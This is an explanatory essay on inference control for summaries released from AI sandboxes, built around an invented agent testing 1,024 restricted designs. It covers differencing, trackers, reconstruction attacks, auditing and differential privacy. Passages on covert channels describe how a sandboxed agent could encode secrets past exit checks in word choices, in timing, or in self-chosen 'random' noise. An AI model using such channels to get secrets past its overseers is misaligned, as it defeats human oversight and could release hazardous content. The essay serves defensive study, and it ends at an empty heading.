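# Inference control when overseers only see summaries of sandboxed AI work

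## What a sandbox keeps in and what its reports let out

A sandbox is a sealed computing environment whose contents may leave only through a defined exit. Organisations use one when a computation needs material they do not want to circulate, such as medical records, trade secrets or hazardous content (information that would help someone cause serious harm). An AI system inside the sandbox can read the material, run programs on it and write up the results. An overseer, a person or body outside the sandbox, still has to judge whether the work was sound and should continue. The overseer sees only derived outputs: summaries, counts, redacted texts, trained models or verdicts that the system computed from the contents and someone then released. Inference control means limiting what readers can work out from these outputs.

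The AI in the sandbox produces a candidate output, a checker (a person or a program) compares it with a set of rules at the exit, and the overseer reads whatever passes. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) calls the exit check an airlock and points out that the assessment changes there. Inside the sandbox, the operator knows who is working, logs what they do and can stop them from bringing in outside data. If a recipient works under similar controls, the checker can consider that recipient's knowledge and tools. For a public output, the checker has to consider everybody's. Overseers fall between these two cases, since the operator knows who they are but people forward reports.

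Versions of this arrangement are already in daily use. Under OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy*, researchers may take only aggregated results out of a secure store of English patient records, and only after two trained checkers have confirmed that the results don't identify anyone. In Anthropic's (2026) pilot on the use of its chatbot Claude, outside researchers saw only categories and percentages, not conversations. Commercial reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long text before answering, typically show the user only the answer and a short summary of that text, as Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) describe in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*.

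Anyone who studies derived outputs assumes that the boundary itself holds, and incidents in 2026 show that it sometimes does not.

### Access control and inference control

Access control, which includes passwords, permissions, encryption and sandboxing, determines who may open what. Inference control deals with readers who work out a secret from material they are allowed to see.

In *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning (1980) reviewed the standard protections of the time, including access controls, limits on information flow and encryption, and concluded that none of them dealt successfully with this problem. They fail because the operator releases the statistics on purpose, and statistics contain "small vestiges" of the data behind them, as Denning and Schlorer (1983) put it in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*. A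 reader who collects enough vestiges, or who already knows something about the data, can reconstruct part of it.

Stronger isolation does not change this. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) studies AI services that run in hardware-isolated parts of a computer, where users can verify which software is handling their confidential requests. It warns that even there, outputs carry information derived from the user and may reveal more than anyone intended. It proposes letting users check each disclosure against a declared purpose, but this helps only as far as the user can foresee what a reader will infer.

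### A thousand designs and one secret

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case in which a sandboxed agent tests 1,024 designs for a restricted device. Every design goes through a quick early screen, and eight pass. Those eight get a final test, and exactly one passes. The identity of that design is the secret. The overseer wants to know whether the agent ran the tests properly and kept to its task, and can in principle learn both without learning which design passed.

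A reader who has the catalogue of designs and knows only that exactly one works gives each design a chance of 1 in 1,024 before any report arrives. By Bayes' rule, a design's new chance after a report is proportional to its old chance multiplied by the probability that this report would have appeared if that design were the winner. If the report would have been equally likely whichever design had won, the chances stay the same; otherwise, the report leaks information about the winner. Leakage here means the improvement in a reader's ability to guess the secret after seeing the output.

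| Report that the overseer receives | Designs still in play | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tested every design and kept to the protocol | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| The winner is in the first half of the catalogue | 512 | 1 in 512 |
| The names of the eight designs that passed the early screen | 8 | 1 in 8 |
| Those eight names, plus the seven that failed the final test | 1 | certain |

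The list of eight names makes a correct guess 128 times as likely. A checker might well approve it anyway, because it doesn't identify the winner and looks like the sort of intermediate result that an overseer ought to have.

The strictest standard counts any change in a reader's beliefs as a breach. This is roughly what computer scientists mean by noninterference, the requirement that changing the secret never changes what an outside observer sees. The definition in *Epistemic privacy* is slightly looser. A secret stays private if the disclosure makes no reader more confident in it, within stated assumptions about what readers already know, but readers may become less confident. That allowance makes sense for a patient's diagnosis, where leaving readers less sure of the illness does no harm. It helps little in a search with a single winner, because the chances must add up to one, and a report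 that rules out 512 failures therefore doubles the chance of each remaining design.

### Content, form and the pattern of release

Information about the secret can reach a reader by three routes, and a check that blocks one may have no effect on the others.

The most familiar is the content of the output combined with what the reader already knows, called background knowledge. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the EU's joint body of privacy regulators, gives an example in its draft guidelines on anonymisation, published in July 2026. A company announces that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers, and that the five in one team cost €480,000. Neither document contains an individual salary, but anyone with both can work out that the sixth engineer earns €70,000. In the running example, suppose the summary mentions that the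 winning design weighed 412 grams. Most readers learn nothing useful from that, but a reader with a table of weights may find exactly one match. A checker without the table cannot notice the problem.

Health-data checkers try to work out in advance what a reader could calculate from an output. Under the rules in UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, a guide for users of another British research environment, reviewers reject any output with a count below ten, including zero. They also reject tables in which the researcher has blanked out a small count but a reader could calculate it from the remaining figures. Such rules rest on the assumption that small numbers are the dangerous ones. Applied to the device, they would stop the overseer from reading that one design passed but would still let the overseer see the figure of 412 grams.

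An output can also carry hidden information in its form, such as its wording. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who gives confidential data to somebody else's program and has blocked all unauthorised access. The program's owner must still receive a bill, and the program can encode the customer's data in the figures on it. Lampson estimated that a restricted format for bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more drastic measures. Even ten bits are enough to identify the winning design among 1,024, since 1,024 is two to the tenth power. A summary can carry ten bits if it has ten places where either of two words would do. Unlike the salary subtraction, this route needs a sender that encodes the secret and a reader who knows the code, so how much it matters depends on how far one trusts the agent.

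Information can still get out through the pattern of release: when an output arrives, how long it is, and whether it arrives at all. If the agent works through the catalogue in order and reports as soon as a design passes the final test, the time of the report shows roughly how far down the list that design is, even if the report is only the word "done".

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) measured a leak of this kind in commercial chatbots. Encryption hides the words of a reply, but most services send replies piece by piece, and an eavesdropper on the network can see the size and timing of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or put 100 phrasings of a question about the legality of money laundering to 28 language models, 100 times each, along with more than 11,000 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the target topic from sizes and timings alone, then estimated how the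 attack would perform if there were 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 of the models, an eavesdropper would find between 5 and 20 per cent of the target conversations with no false alarms. Padding the pieces, sending them in batches and injecting dummy ones each weakened the attack but did not stop it.

The result only partly applies to oversight. The classifiers learned from thousands of labelled replies, whereas an overseer may get one report from a sandbox and have nothing to compare it with. An overseer who receives daily reports from the same agent for a year is much closer to the eavesdropper's position. Information can also still leak through billing, as Lampson described. Zhang and colleagues recovered the length of a commercial model's hidden reasoning by subtracting the visible text from the total in its usage count.

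Refusals release information by the same route. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* starts from the observation that a database releases information when it declines to answer a question. An overseer might ask about each family of designs in turn whether it includes the winner. If the checker passes every "no" and withholds every "yes", the first withheld answer identifies the winning family.

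### When the content is hazardous

Most of the examples so far concern privacy, where a leak harms the person whose secret gets out. Hazardous content causes harm through what it enables readers to do. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He classified these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can fill them in. An attention hazard comes from merely pointing to a potent possibility, even if the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and the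 pointer shortens the search.

In the running example, the specification of the winning design is a data hazard, and an exit check can look for it. The sentence "one of the designs works" is an idea hazard, and it is close to the least that any honest report would contain. Bostrom noted that merely showing that something is possible can make it more likely that someone will try to replicate it and succeed.

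An outsider with the same catalogue might think there is a 5 per cent chance that one of the designs works, and would have to build and test them one at a time. If one does work, finding it takes about 512 tests on average. If none does, the outsider runs all 1,024 for nothing. Taking both cases into account, the expected number of tests per success is close to 20,000, so there is little reason to start. A report that one design works cuts that to about 512, a factor of almost 40, without naming the design. For an outsider who was already 95 per cent sure, the same report removes only about a tenth of the work. The harm in reporting that a design works therefore depends heavily on what readers already believed, which the exit checker can seldom know.

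Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a real attempt to separate the layers. Before its researchers published a study in *Science* in October 2025 on weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders, they sorted their data and code into tiers, from low-risk summaries to critical software. A nonprofit now vets the scientists who ask for restricted material. The published paper still revealed that the weaknesses existed, but Microsoft and its partners had removed much of the danger by delaying disclosure until protective patches were in wide use. Where no patch is possible, the idea remains exposed even if the tiers protect the data.

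Withholding a summary can also reveal information. Bostrom observed that efforts to hide an idea can backfire, because an adversary who notices them has reason to think the idea is worth having. If an overseer's office publishes routine summaries of every project except one, the omission shows readers which project to investigate.

### Protected entries and protected facts

A protected entry is a secret confined to one record or one run, such as a patient's diagnosis or a single test result. A protected fact is a secret about the work as a whole, such as which method succeeds. Nearly all inference control theory was developed for entries, so how much of it applies to a sandbox for hazardous work depends on which kind of secret the sandbox has to protect.

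The EDPB draft suggests a legal test for whether an output discloses something about a person. The test compares the output produced from the full data with the output produced after removing that person's records. If a reader can draw the same conclusion from both versions, the conclusion rests on the population at large and the output does not disclose anything about the individual. In the draft's example, a bank's old loan records show that people with a certain combination of attributes tend not to repay, and the bank applies this pattern to a new applicant who was never in the records. The applicant may be harmed, but the anonymised records can still count as anonymous because the bank used a generalisation.

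The verdict reverses if the subject is a device instead of the borrower. "Designs with these attributes tend to work" is also a generalisation that still holds if any single record is removed, but it is exactly the kind of information the sandbox exists to keep in.

With one final test per design, the two kinds of secret coincide, because deleting the winner's row from the log also removes the evidence that it works. If the agent instead repeats the final test fifty times on each of the eight finalists, any one of the four hundred results could be deleted without changing the conclusion. A method that hides every individual result may therefore still reveal the winner. Averaging over more runs makes this worse, because each result affects the average less while the averages show more clearly which design is best.

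Unlike an entry, a fact can also be rediscovered outside the sandbox. Anyone with the catalogue and enough patience can find the design that works by experiment, which is not possible for a stranger's diagnosis. For a protected fact, inference control can at most avoid shortening that search.

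## How counts and averages reveal single entries

The oldest way to protect an entry is to publish only totals that include it. According to Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Inference Control*, compilers of economic data were using this method in the 1920s to mask individual firms' figures. A total over many records hides each of them as long as readers never get a second total to compare it with.

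Suppose the agent in the running example uses a looser early screen, so that more designs pass. The overseer asks how many designs in one family passed and gets 12, then asks for the same count without design 17 and gets 11. Design 17 therefore passed. If the second answer had been 12, design 17 would have failed, so the two counts reveal its result either way. Both counts are above the minimum of ten that UK LLC's reviewers apply, and a checker who saw only one of them would have no reason to block it.

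This is a differencing attack, and it can happen by accident. If the agent reports a total on Monday, then removes design 17 on Tuesday because of a labelling error and reports a corrected total, anyone who sees both reports can do the same subtraction and work out design 17's value.

### Trackers

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979) showed in *The Tracker* that refusing questions about small groups almost never protects anybody, even if the database also refuses questions about very large groups. Large groups matter because a reader who knows the total for everyone and the total for everyone but Alice can subtract to find Alice's figure. With n records and a minimum group size of k, a database with both limits answers only questions about groups of between k and n − k records.

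The attack pads the forbidden group with other records and then subtracts the padding. Let C be the group that is too small to ask about, and let q stand for a count or a sum. The reader picks any group T with between 2k and n − 2k members, which is the tracker. Asking about T and about everything outside T, and adding the two answers, gives the total for the whole database, Q. The reader then asks about "C or T" and about "C or not T". Every record in C falls into both of these groups and every other record falls into exactly one, so

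q(C) = q(C or T) + q(C or not T) − Q.

When C is below the minimum, all four of the groups that the reader asked about fall within the permitted range, so the database answers. (A variant of the formula deals with groups that are too large.)

The paper's example is a college with twelve employees and a minimum group size of two. A reader wants the salary of Dodd, a female professor of computer science, and uses "men" as the tracker.

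| Group in the question | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men, or female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women, or female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

The counts give 8 + 5 − 12 = 1, so Dodd is the only person who fits the description. The salaries give 119 + 90 − 194 = 15, so she earns $15,000. The same tracker works on every other small group in the database, and a reader can find a tracker without knowing anything about the people in it beforehand. Denning and colleagues concluded that almost all databases have such trackers. Raising k above a quarter of the records rules them out, but the database can then answer very little, and other attacks may still work.

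Trackers work only if the reader can choose the questions. An overseer who can query a sandbox freely can do this. Fixing the questions in advance, as a standard monthly report does, therefore protects against trackers, but it also prevents the overseer from following up on anything odd.

### Blanked cells

Published tables have the same weakness even when nobody can ask questions, because they usually include totals next to the parts. One column of a table in Denning and Schlorer contains the counts 7, 1, 27 and 3, with a total of 38. Blanking only the 1 doesn't hide it, because a reader can subtract the other three counts from the total. The agency also has to blank another figure in the same column, and then one more in each of those two rows, so that the four blanks form the corners of a rectangle. Hiding one number this way requires blanking four cells in a table with two attributes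 and eight in a table with three, and the number doubles with each further attribute.

Even when some counts are hidden, the remaining figures narrow them down. *Inference Control* has a table of students by major and minor subject in which only two people combine geology with chemistry. The university blanks that cell and three others. If it also publishes the row and column totals, readers can calculate that the hidden number is between 0 and 13. If it also publishes its rule of blanking only counts below three, plus any others needed to protect them, readers can infer that at least one of the four hidden numbers is below three. The geology–chemistry cell can then only be 0, 1, 2, 11, 12 or 13, which rules out more than half of the original possibilities.

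### Reconstructing the whole file

Differencing recovers one entry at a time, but in 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a reader with enough answers can recover nearly a whole database, even if every answer is slightly wrong. In their setting, each of n records holds one secret bit, such as pass or fail. The reader can ask how many records in any chosen subset are passes, and each answer is off by at most E.

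Suppose first that a reader gets a count of passes for every possible subset of designs, each accurate to within E, and then finds a list of passes and fails that fits every count to within E. That list has at most 4E mistakes. Consider the subset of designs that passed but that the list marks as failures. Its true count is its full size, and the list's count is zero. Both are within E of the published count, so they differ by at most 2E, and the subset contains at most 2E designs. By the same argument, the list marks at most 2E failed designs as passes.

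Nobody could ask about every subset of 1,024 designs, but Dinur and Nissim's more worrying result is that random subsets are enough, and only about n times the square of its logarithm are needed. If the errors are small compared with the square root of n, a computer can find, in reasonable time, a list that is right about all but a small fraction of the entries. For 1,024 designs, the square root is 32 and the number of questions is about 100,000, though these figures only indicate the scale because the theorem describes what happens as databases grow. The square root matters because the number of passes in a random subset varies by chance on roughly that scale, and smaller errors can't hide the differences between a right list and a badly wrong one.

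Recovering "all but a small fraction" of the entries can mean very little when the secret is rare. If eight designs out of 1,024 pass, guessing "fail" for every one is right 1,016 times without asking any questions. A reconstruction with 99 per cent accuracy could therefore have missed all eight passing designs. Accuracy has to be compared with what a reader could have guessed without the summaries, and much of the argument about the US census has been about that comparison.

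### The 2010 census

The US Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 count, most of them for single census blocks, the smallest of which had one resident. It swapped some households' records between places before making the tables. The Bureau considered this enough protection for tables but not for individual records, which it released only as a 10 per cent sample for areas of at least 100,000 people.

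Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether the lighter treatment of tables was justified. They treated each published count as an equation about unknown people and used a solver to find a list of people that satisfied all the equations for an area. For a South Dakota block with one resident, no solver is needed, because one table gives the person's race, another the sex and age band, and another the ethnicity. Using 34 of the 180 sets of tables, the team produced a record of block, sex, age, race and ethnicity for each of the 308.7 million people counted.

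A list of records can fit the tables and still be wrong. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions were possible and that each would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues calculated how far any two fitting lists could differ. With ages grouped into 38 bands, they found that only one list fitted the tables in 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, which answers the objection about multiple reconstructions for those blocks. Across the whole country, at most 20.1 per cent of records could differ. An attacker can do the same calculation from public tables and so knows which blocks' reconstructions to trust.

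Attaching names is a separate step. The team matched the reconstructed records by block, sex and age to two files that contained names, then checked the race and ethnicity they had inferred against people's confidential census answers. One file came from commercial data brokers, and the other came from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with excellent information.

| How the attacker infers race and ethnicity | Correct matches, commercial names | Correct matches, census names |
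|---|---|---|
| From the reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| By guessing the block's most common group | 45.9% | 76.6% |

In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis objects that guessing does about as well as the attack, and argues that such guessing merely uses the inferences a census is supposed to make possible.

In the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in summer 2025, Abowd and colleagues accept the comparison but not the conclusion. Guessing works because most people resemble their neighbours, and it is always wrong about those who don't. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, 3.4 million people were the only person of their sex and age in their block and did not belong to its most common racial and ethnic group. The attack inferred their answers with 95 per cent accuracy. If the Bureau had left such a person out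 of the tables, the attack would have had no record to match. Its accuracy on these people is much better evidence of a leak than the national averages, which are almost no evidence by themselves.

In *Escalation of Commitment*, Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024) raise further objections. They show that reconstructing the records of more than 90 per cent of the population takes only a few tables and simple arithmetic, and conclude that the Bureau was wrong to blame advances in technology. That criticism seems fair, but the attack is no less dangerous for being easy. They also call the confirmation step circular. If ten women in a block have the same age band, race and ethnicity, the procedure can assign them ten names in any order and then "confirm" all ten, because the identifier used to check each match came from the name file. This objection weakens the headline totals, but it applies much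 less to people who are unique in their block, since the attacker learns their race from the tables and not from the name file.

Researchers also dispute how many people are exposed. Muralidhar and Ruggles report that 17.4 per cent of people are unique by sex and age group, while Abowd and colleagues find 44 per cent using exact or finely banded ages. Muralidhar and Ruggles also note that nobody has documented a real re-identification from these tables. The commercial files matched the census on person, block, sex and age band for only 37 per cent of their records, so an attacker in 2010 would have had many wrong addresses and ages.

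For the 2020 census, the Bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to the statistics. In June 2026, a new order banned it from using noise to protect privacy, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Bureau officials have since conceded that the ban will make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. This is expected, because an agency that cannot add noise has to withhold some figures, along with others that could be used to calculate them.

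### Auditing the questions

A database can log the questions it has answered, instead of limiting the size of groups, and refuse any new question whose answer would reveal a single record's value. Denning and Schlorer describe a program that does this for sums, called the audit expert. It keeps a grid with one column per record and one row per question, and each row marks the records that the question covered. When a new question arrives, the program adds a row and simplifies the grid, as in solving simultaneous equations. If any row is left with a single mark, a reader could work out that record's value, so the program refuses the question. In the differencing example, subtracting the second question from the first leaves a mark only under design 17, so the overseer would not receive the second count.

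The method catches exact disclosures but not close estimates. It also depends on knowing who is asking. *Inference Control* warns that two users may collude or one user may register under two names. Since overseers forward reports to each other, an auditor at a sandbox exit would have to treat all of them as one reader who remembers everything.

An auditor's refusals can also leak information, as the withheld answer about the winning family of designs did. Suppose an overseer may ask for the highest test score in any group of designs, and learns that the highest among designs 1, 2 and 3 is 90. The overseer then asks for the highest score among designs 1 and 2. If either scored 90, the auditor answers 90, which reveals no single score. If both scored lower, the answer would reveal that design 3 scored 90, so the auditor refuses. Because the auditor refuses only in that case, the overseer can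 infer design 3's score from the refusal.

Simulatable auditing fixes this by making the auditor decide without using the true answer. The auditor considers every answer consistent with what it has already released, and refuses if any of them would expose an entry. The reader could do the same calculation, so a refusal reveals nothing new. In the example, the auditor refuses the second question whatever the scores are. Jagannathan and Wright (2007), in *Private Inference Control For Aggregate Database Queries*, credit the idea to Kenthapadi and colleagues and point out that refusals also reveal nothing new under any rule based only on the pattern of questions. Their own rule is that no question may cover a record that an earlier question covered. This is safe but very restrictive, because nobody can ask anything else after one total for the whole database.

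The audit expert already passes this test for sums, because its grid stores which records each question covered but not their values. Pass-or-fail results are harder to handle, because a count of zero reveals that every design in the group failed, even if it answers the first question asked. Any count might turn out to be zero, so an auditor that followed the principle strictly would have to refuse every count. It could instead refuse only when a revealing answer is likely enough, but then somebody has to estimate what the reader already believes.

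### Checking outputs by hand

Secure research environments mostly rely on people applying rules of thumb. Many British ones organise their work around a checklist called the Five Safes. The operator asks whether the project has a proper purpose, whether the people are trained and accredited, whether the setting prevents unauthorised copying, how identifiable the data are, and whether the outputs are safe to release. Strength in one area can offset weakness in another, so output checkers don't have to plan for every conceivable reader.

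Minimum counts are the best known of the output rules, but they don't work well for amounts. For example, twelve firms might have combined sales of £100 million, with £80 million from one firm and £15 million from another. The total passes the minimum count because it covers twelve firms, but the second firm can subtract its own sales and learn that its larger rival sold at most £85 million. A dominance rule blocks such totals. The version that Denning and Schlorer describe, which the US Census Bureau used for economic data, withholds a total if n or fewer contributors make up more than k per cent of it. The Bureau usually kept n and k secret, presumably because a reader who knows the rule can learn something from its use, as with the blanked geology students.

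Human checkers look for disclosures that thresholds miss. In the mid-1990s Anderson evaluated a system that supplied drug companies with prescribing figures, with letters in place of doctors' names. He recounts in *Inference Control* how a sales representative who knew that a certain doctor had gone skiing in the third week of January could recognise her from the dip in her column. The designers switched from numbers to percentages, dropped some doctors at random and shifted some of the dates. That worked until a competitor began to offer similar data with different protections. By 2015 people had realised that a company with access to both systems could occasionally deduce a doctor's prescribing behaviour, which neither operator could have discovered by checking only its own outputs.

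Because checking by hand is slow, a British project built SACRO, a set of semi-automated tools that run the standard tests while the researcher is producing a table and give the checker a list of what passed, what failed and what needs judgement. An AI sandbox would need at least this much automation, because an agent can produce more tables in an hour than two people can read in a week. The trust behind the Five Safes is harder to transfer to AI agents. Checkers look mainly for honest mistakes because an accredited researcher who smuggled data out would risk their career, and an operator can't hold an AI agent to account in this way.

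It also matters who receives the summaries. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation* (2026) warn against treating a contract as a legal prohibition, and against assuming that somebody lacks the motive to identify people. They list rogue employees, cybercriminals and foreign intelligence agencies among the readers who may need to be considered. The draft is about personal data, but the same list would suit a sandbox that holds hazardous content.

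### Trained models

A checker can count the records behind each cell of a table, but no minimum-count rule applies to the numerical weights of a trained model, which sometimes number in the billions. Brännvall and colleagues write that a model can fall anywhere between a table and a copy of the data. The few coefficients of a simple regression are summary statistics, whereas a large model can retain details of individual records.

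The EDPB draft brings AI models under the same test as other aggregated data. It calls for testing, and its consultation ran until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). In their reply, Brännvall and colleagues objected that the draft doesn't explain how to design a test or how much a good result proves. The most common test is membership inference, in which an attacker uses the model's behavior on a record to guess whether that record was in the training data. In their hypothetical example, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among a thousand training records, it would flag about one by chance even if nothing leaked, and a few more would not stand out. A clean result therefore can't rule out a leak that affects several people in every thousand.

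That gap is serious because the draft requires the risk to be insignificant for every person in the data. Leaks tend to affect unusual records, and an average over all records hides them. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to calibrate their attacks like laboratory instruments, by first trying them on models with known leaks and then reporting the smallest leak each attack can detect and whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate leaks. Some approaches are less demanding. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, has applicants fill in a questionnaire about how they built the model, and attack testing is one of its many items. SACRO's tools for machine learning check the model's type and settings before training and run attacks afterwards. For a regression with a handful of coefficients and several thousand patients, the questionnaire may well be enough, though Brännvall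 and colleagues leave this open.

How a model is released matters as much as how it is tested. If a model stays with its provider and users can only send it questions, the provider can limit the questions or withdraw the service when somebody invents a better attack, although users keep the answers they already have. Published weights cannot be recalled. The EDPB draft says that anonymous data become personal again once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, but for weights that thousands of people have downloaded, this changes little besides their legal status. Passing tests against today's attacks is therefore weak evidence that publishing the weights is safe. A mathematical guarantee against any attack would be better, but the draft does not mention differential privacy, the standard way to get one.

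### Rules that let facts through

Suppose the sandboxed agent runs 200 tests on each of two ways of making the device. Method A works 170 times and fails 30 times, while method B works 20 times and fails 180 times. All four counts are above ten, no run dominates a total, and the table has no blanks that a reader could fill in. Leaving out any one run of method A changes its success rate only from 85 per cent to 84.9 or 85.4. A conscientious checker who applied the minimum count and dominance rules would release this table, and every reader would learn which method to use. The checker would withhold a note that a full disk had crashed one run, because the note describes a single run.

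The rules are working as designed. Abowd and colleagues, like the EDPB draft in its treatment of loan records, hold that statistical agencies should not try to prevent inferences about a whole population. The rules therefore loosen as the number of records behind a figure grows. But when the secret is a protected fact, the figures based on the most records are the strongest evidence for it.

Trained models have the same problem. A model trained on the 400 runs could retain no trace of any particular run, and so pass every membership test, but still recommend method A when asked.

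Auditing carries over better than thresholds do, because an auditor considers what all the released answers imply together. To protect a fact, the auditor would start with a list of possibilities (only method A works, only method B works, both work, or neither does) and work out after each release how likely a reader would now find each one. Somebody has to write that list before the work begins, which is feasible for a catalogue of 1,024 designs but much less so for research whose results nobody can foresee.

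## Adding noise: what differential privacy protects

Differential privacy adds a small random error to every answer, which avoids most of the work of auditing. It guarantees that adding, removing or changing one entry barely alters the probabilities of the possible outputs.

Let D and D′ be two versions of a database that differ in a single entry, and let M be a program with some randomness built in that turns a database into a report. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every possible report r,

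P(M(D) = r) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) = r).

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ. When ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no report can be more than 1.65 times as likely with one version of the data as with the other. A reader might know every result except design 17's and think it equally likely to have passed or failed. By Bayes' rule, this reader can be at most 62 per cent sure of either result after seeing the report. When ε is 10, the factor is about 22,000, and the same reader could become almost certain.

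Many systems use a looser definition that adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side. Kifer and Machanavajjhala point out in *Pufferfish* that if δ is one divided by the number of records, a program could publish one randomly chosen record in full and still satisfy the definition. Delta therefore has to be much smaller than that.

### Noise for a count

The amount of noise depends on the sensitivity of the question, which is the most that one entry can change the true answer. For a count, the sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism adds a random number from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls away exponentially on both sides. Its scale, which is also the average size of the error, is the sensitivity divided by epsilon. A count released at an epsilon of 0.5 therefore gets noise of scale 2. If the true count is 12, the published count falls between 10 and 14 about 63 per cent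 of the time. Changing one entry shifts the distribution by at most 1, which changes its height at any point by a factor of at most about 1.65, as the definition requires.

This makes the differencing attack on design 17 less reliable. The counts with and without that design, 12 and 11, might now come out as 13.4 and 12.9, or as 9.8 and 12.1. Only the first count depends on design 17, so the second doesn't help the reader any further, and the limit of 62 per cent still applies.

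### Repeating and rewriting

Each further release about the same entries uses up more protection. Under the basic composition rule, the epsilons add up, so twenty counts of the same family at 0.5 each come to 10. A reader who knows that the rest of the family had 11 passes can average the twenty counts to cancel much of the noise and guess design 17's result correctly nearly four times in five, well short of the near certainty that an epsilon of 10 permits. The odds would shift by the full factor of 22,000 only if all twenty noisy counts fell on the same side of both possible totals, 11 and 12. The chance of them all falling on the true total's side is about one in a million. Basic composition gives the operator a worst case to plan for, but the typical loss is smaller.

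Keeping the total at 0.5 over twenty releases would mean an epsilon of 0.025 for each, and the resulting noise of scale 40 would make the figures useless for a family of a few dozen designs. Drawing the noise once and publishing the same number twenty times keeps the total at 0.5 with much less noise. Epsilons don't add up across separate sets of entries, so if each day's report covers only that day's runs, each run's total stays at 0.5 however long the reporting continues. In a running total, they do add up, because Monday's runs affect every later figure.

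Rewriting a report after its release cannot weaken the guarantee. This property, called post-processing, matters a great deal when language models write the summaries. If a model turns noisy counts into a paragraph, the probability of a given paragraph is the sum, over all possible sets of counts, of the probability of those counts times the probability that the model writes that paragraph from them. Changing one entry in the data changes the probability of each set of counts by at most a factor of e^ε and doesn't affect what the model writes from those counts, so the probability of the paragraph also changes by at most a factor of e^ε. The argument holds for any model, including hostile models and models not yet built.

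The differential privacy guarantee holds only if the model writing the summary sees nothing from the sandbox except the noisy statistics. A model that has also read the logs can put anything from them in the summary. The operator also has to generate the noise outside the agent's control, since an agent that picks its own "random" numbers can pick numbers that encode information.

### General findings survive the noise

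Suppose each of the 1,024 runs measures how much a coating improves a design, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the overseer receives the average. One run can move that average by at most 1/1,024, so at an epsilon of 0.5 the noise has a scale of about 0.002. If the true average is 0.30, the published figure will be between 0.294 and 0.306 about 95 per cent of the time. Every reader learns that the coating works and roughly how well.

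Differential privacy is meant to allow this. Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2020) write in *Attribute Privacy* that differential privacy does not aim to protect information about a population, and that its designers wanted analysts to learn such information without exposing individuals. Ten times as many runs would shrink the noise to a tenth.

Differential privacy also extends to groups. A release with a given epsilon for one entry has k times that epsilon for any k entries together. The average above therefore has an epsilon of 512 for all 1,024 runs together, which gives them practically no protection. To reduce that to 0.5, the operator would have to multiply the noise by 1,024, giving it a scale of 2 when the true average lies between 0 and 1. The published average might then be −1.4 or 1.9, and neither the overseer nor anyone else would learn much about the coating from it.

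Group protection works better when the group is small. If the agent tests each of the eight finalists fifty times, the operator can treat all fifty tests of a design as one entry. That entry can change a count of passes by up to fifty, so the noise at an epsilon of 0.5 has a scale of 100, enough to blur the difference between a design that always passes and one that never does. This larger entry can therefore protect a fact about a single design, but not the coating's effect, which shows up in all the designs.

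### No free lunch

The 62 per cent limit applied to a reader who already knew all the other results. Kifer and Machanavajjhala worked out more generally when such limits hold. A reader's odds shift by at most a factor of e^ε if they regard the entries as independent of each other. If the reader knows of correlations between the entries, some differentially private reports will shift the odds by more than that.

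The reader knows that exactly one of the eight finalists works, so their results are correlated. Moving the win from one design to another changes two entries, which doubles the epsilon from 0.5 to 1. A report could therefore raise the reader's chance of picking the winner from 12.5 per cent to at most 28 per cent. If the results were independent, the limit would be 19 per cent.

Stronger correlations weaken the protection further. Suppose a reader is convinced that the coating works either in every run or in none. That reader could infer the result of any run from the general finding, so the operator could hide the result only by hiding the finding. A definition that protected each entry against every conceivable reader would have to protect against this one too. Kifer and Machanavajjhala proved that such a definition would require any two databases, however different, to produce nearly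 the same reports, which would make the reports useless. They call this "no-free-lunch privacy" and use it to show that a guarantee compatible with useful outputs has to rest on assumptions about the data or the readers.

Tschantz and colleagues, whose argument appears in *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023), defend differential privacy as a causal guarantee, under which an inference about a person is a breach only if that person's data caused it. The EDPB draft applies much the same reasoning to old loan records. Both arguments are convincing for personal data, but they leave the problem unsolved for hazardous content.

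### Protecting chosen secrets

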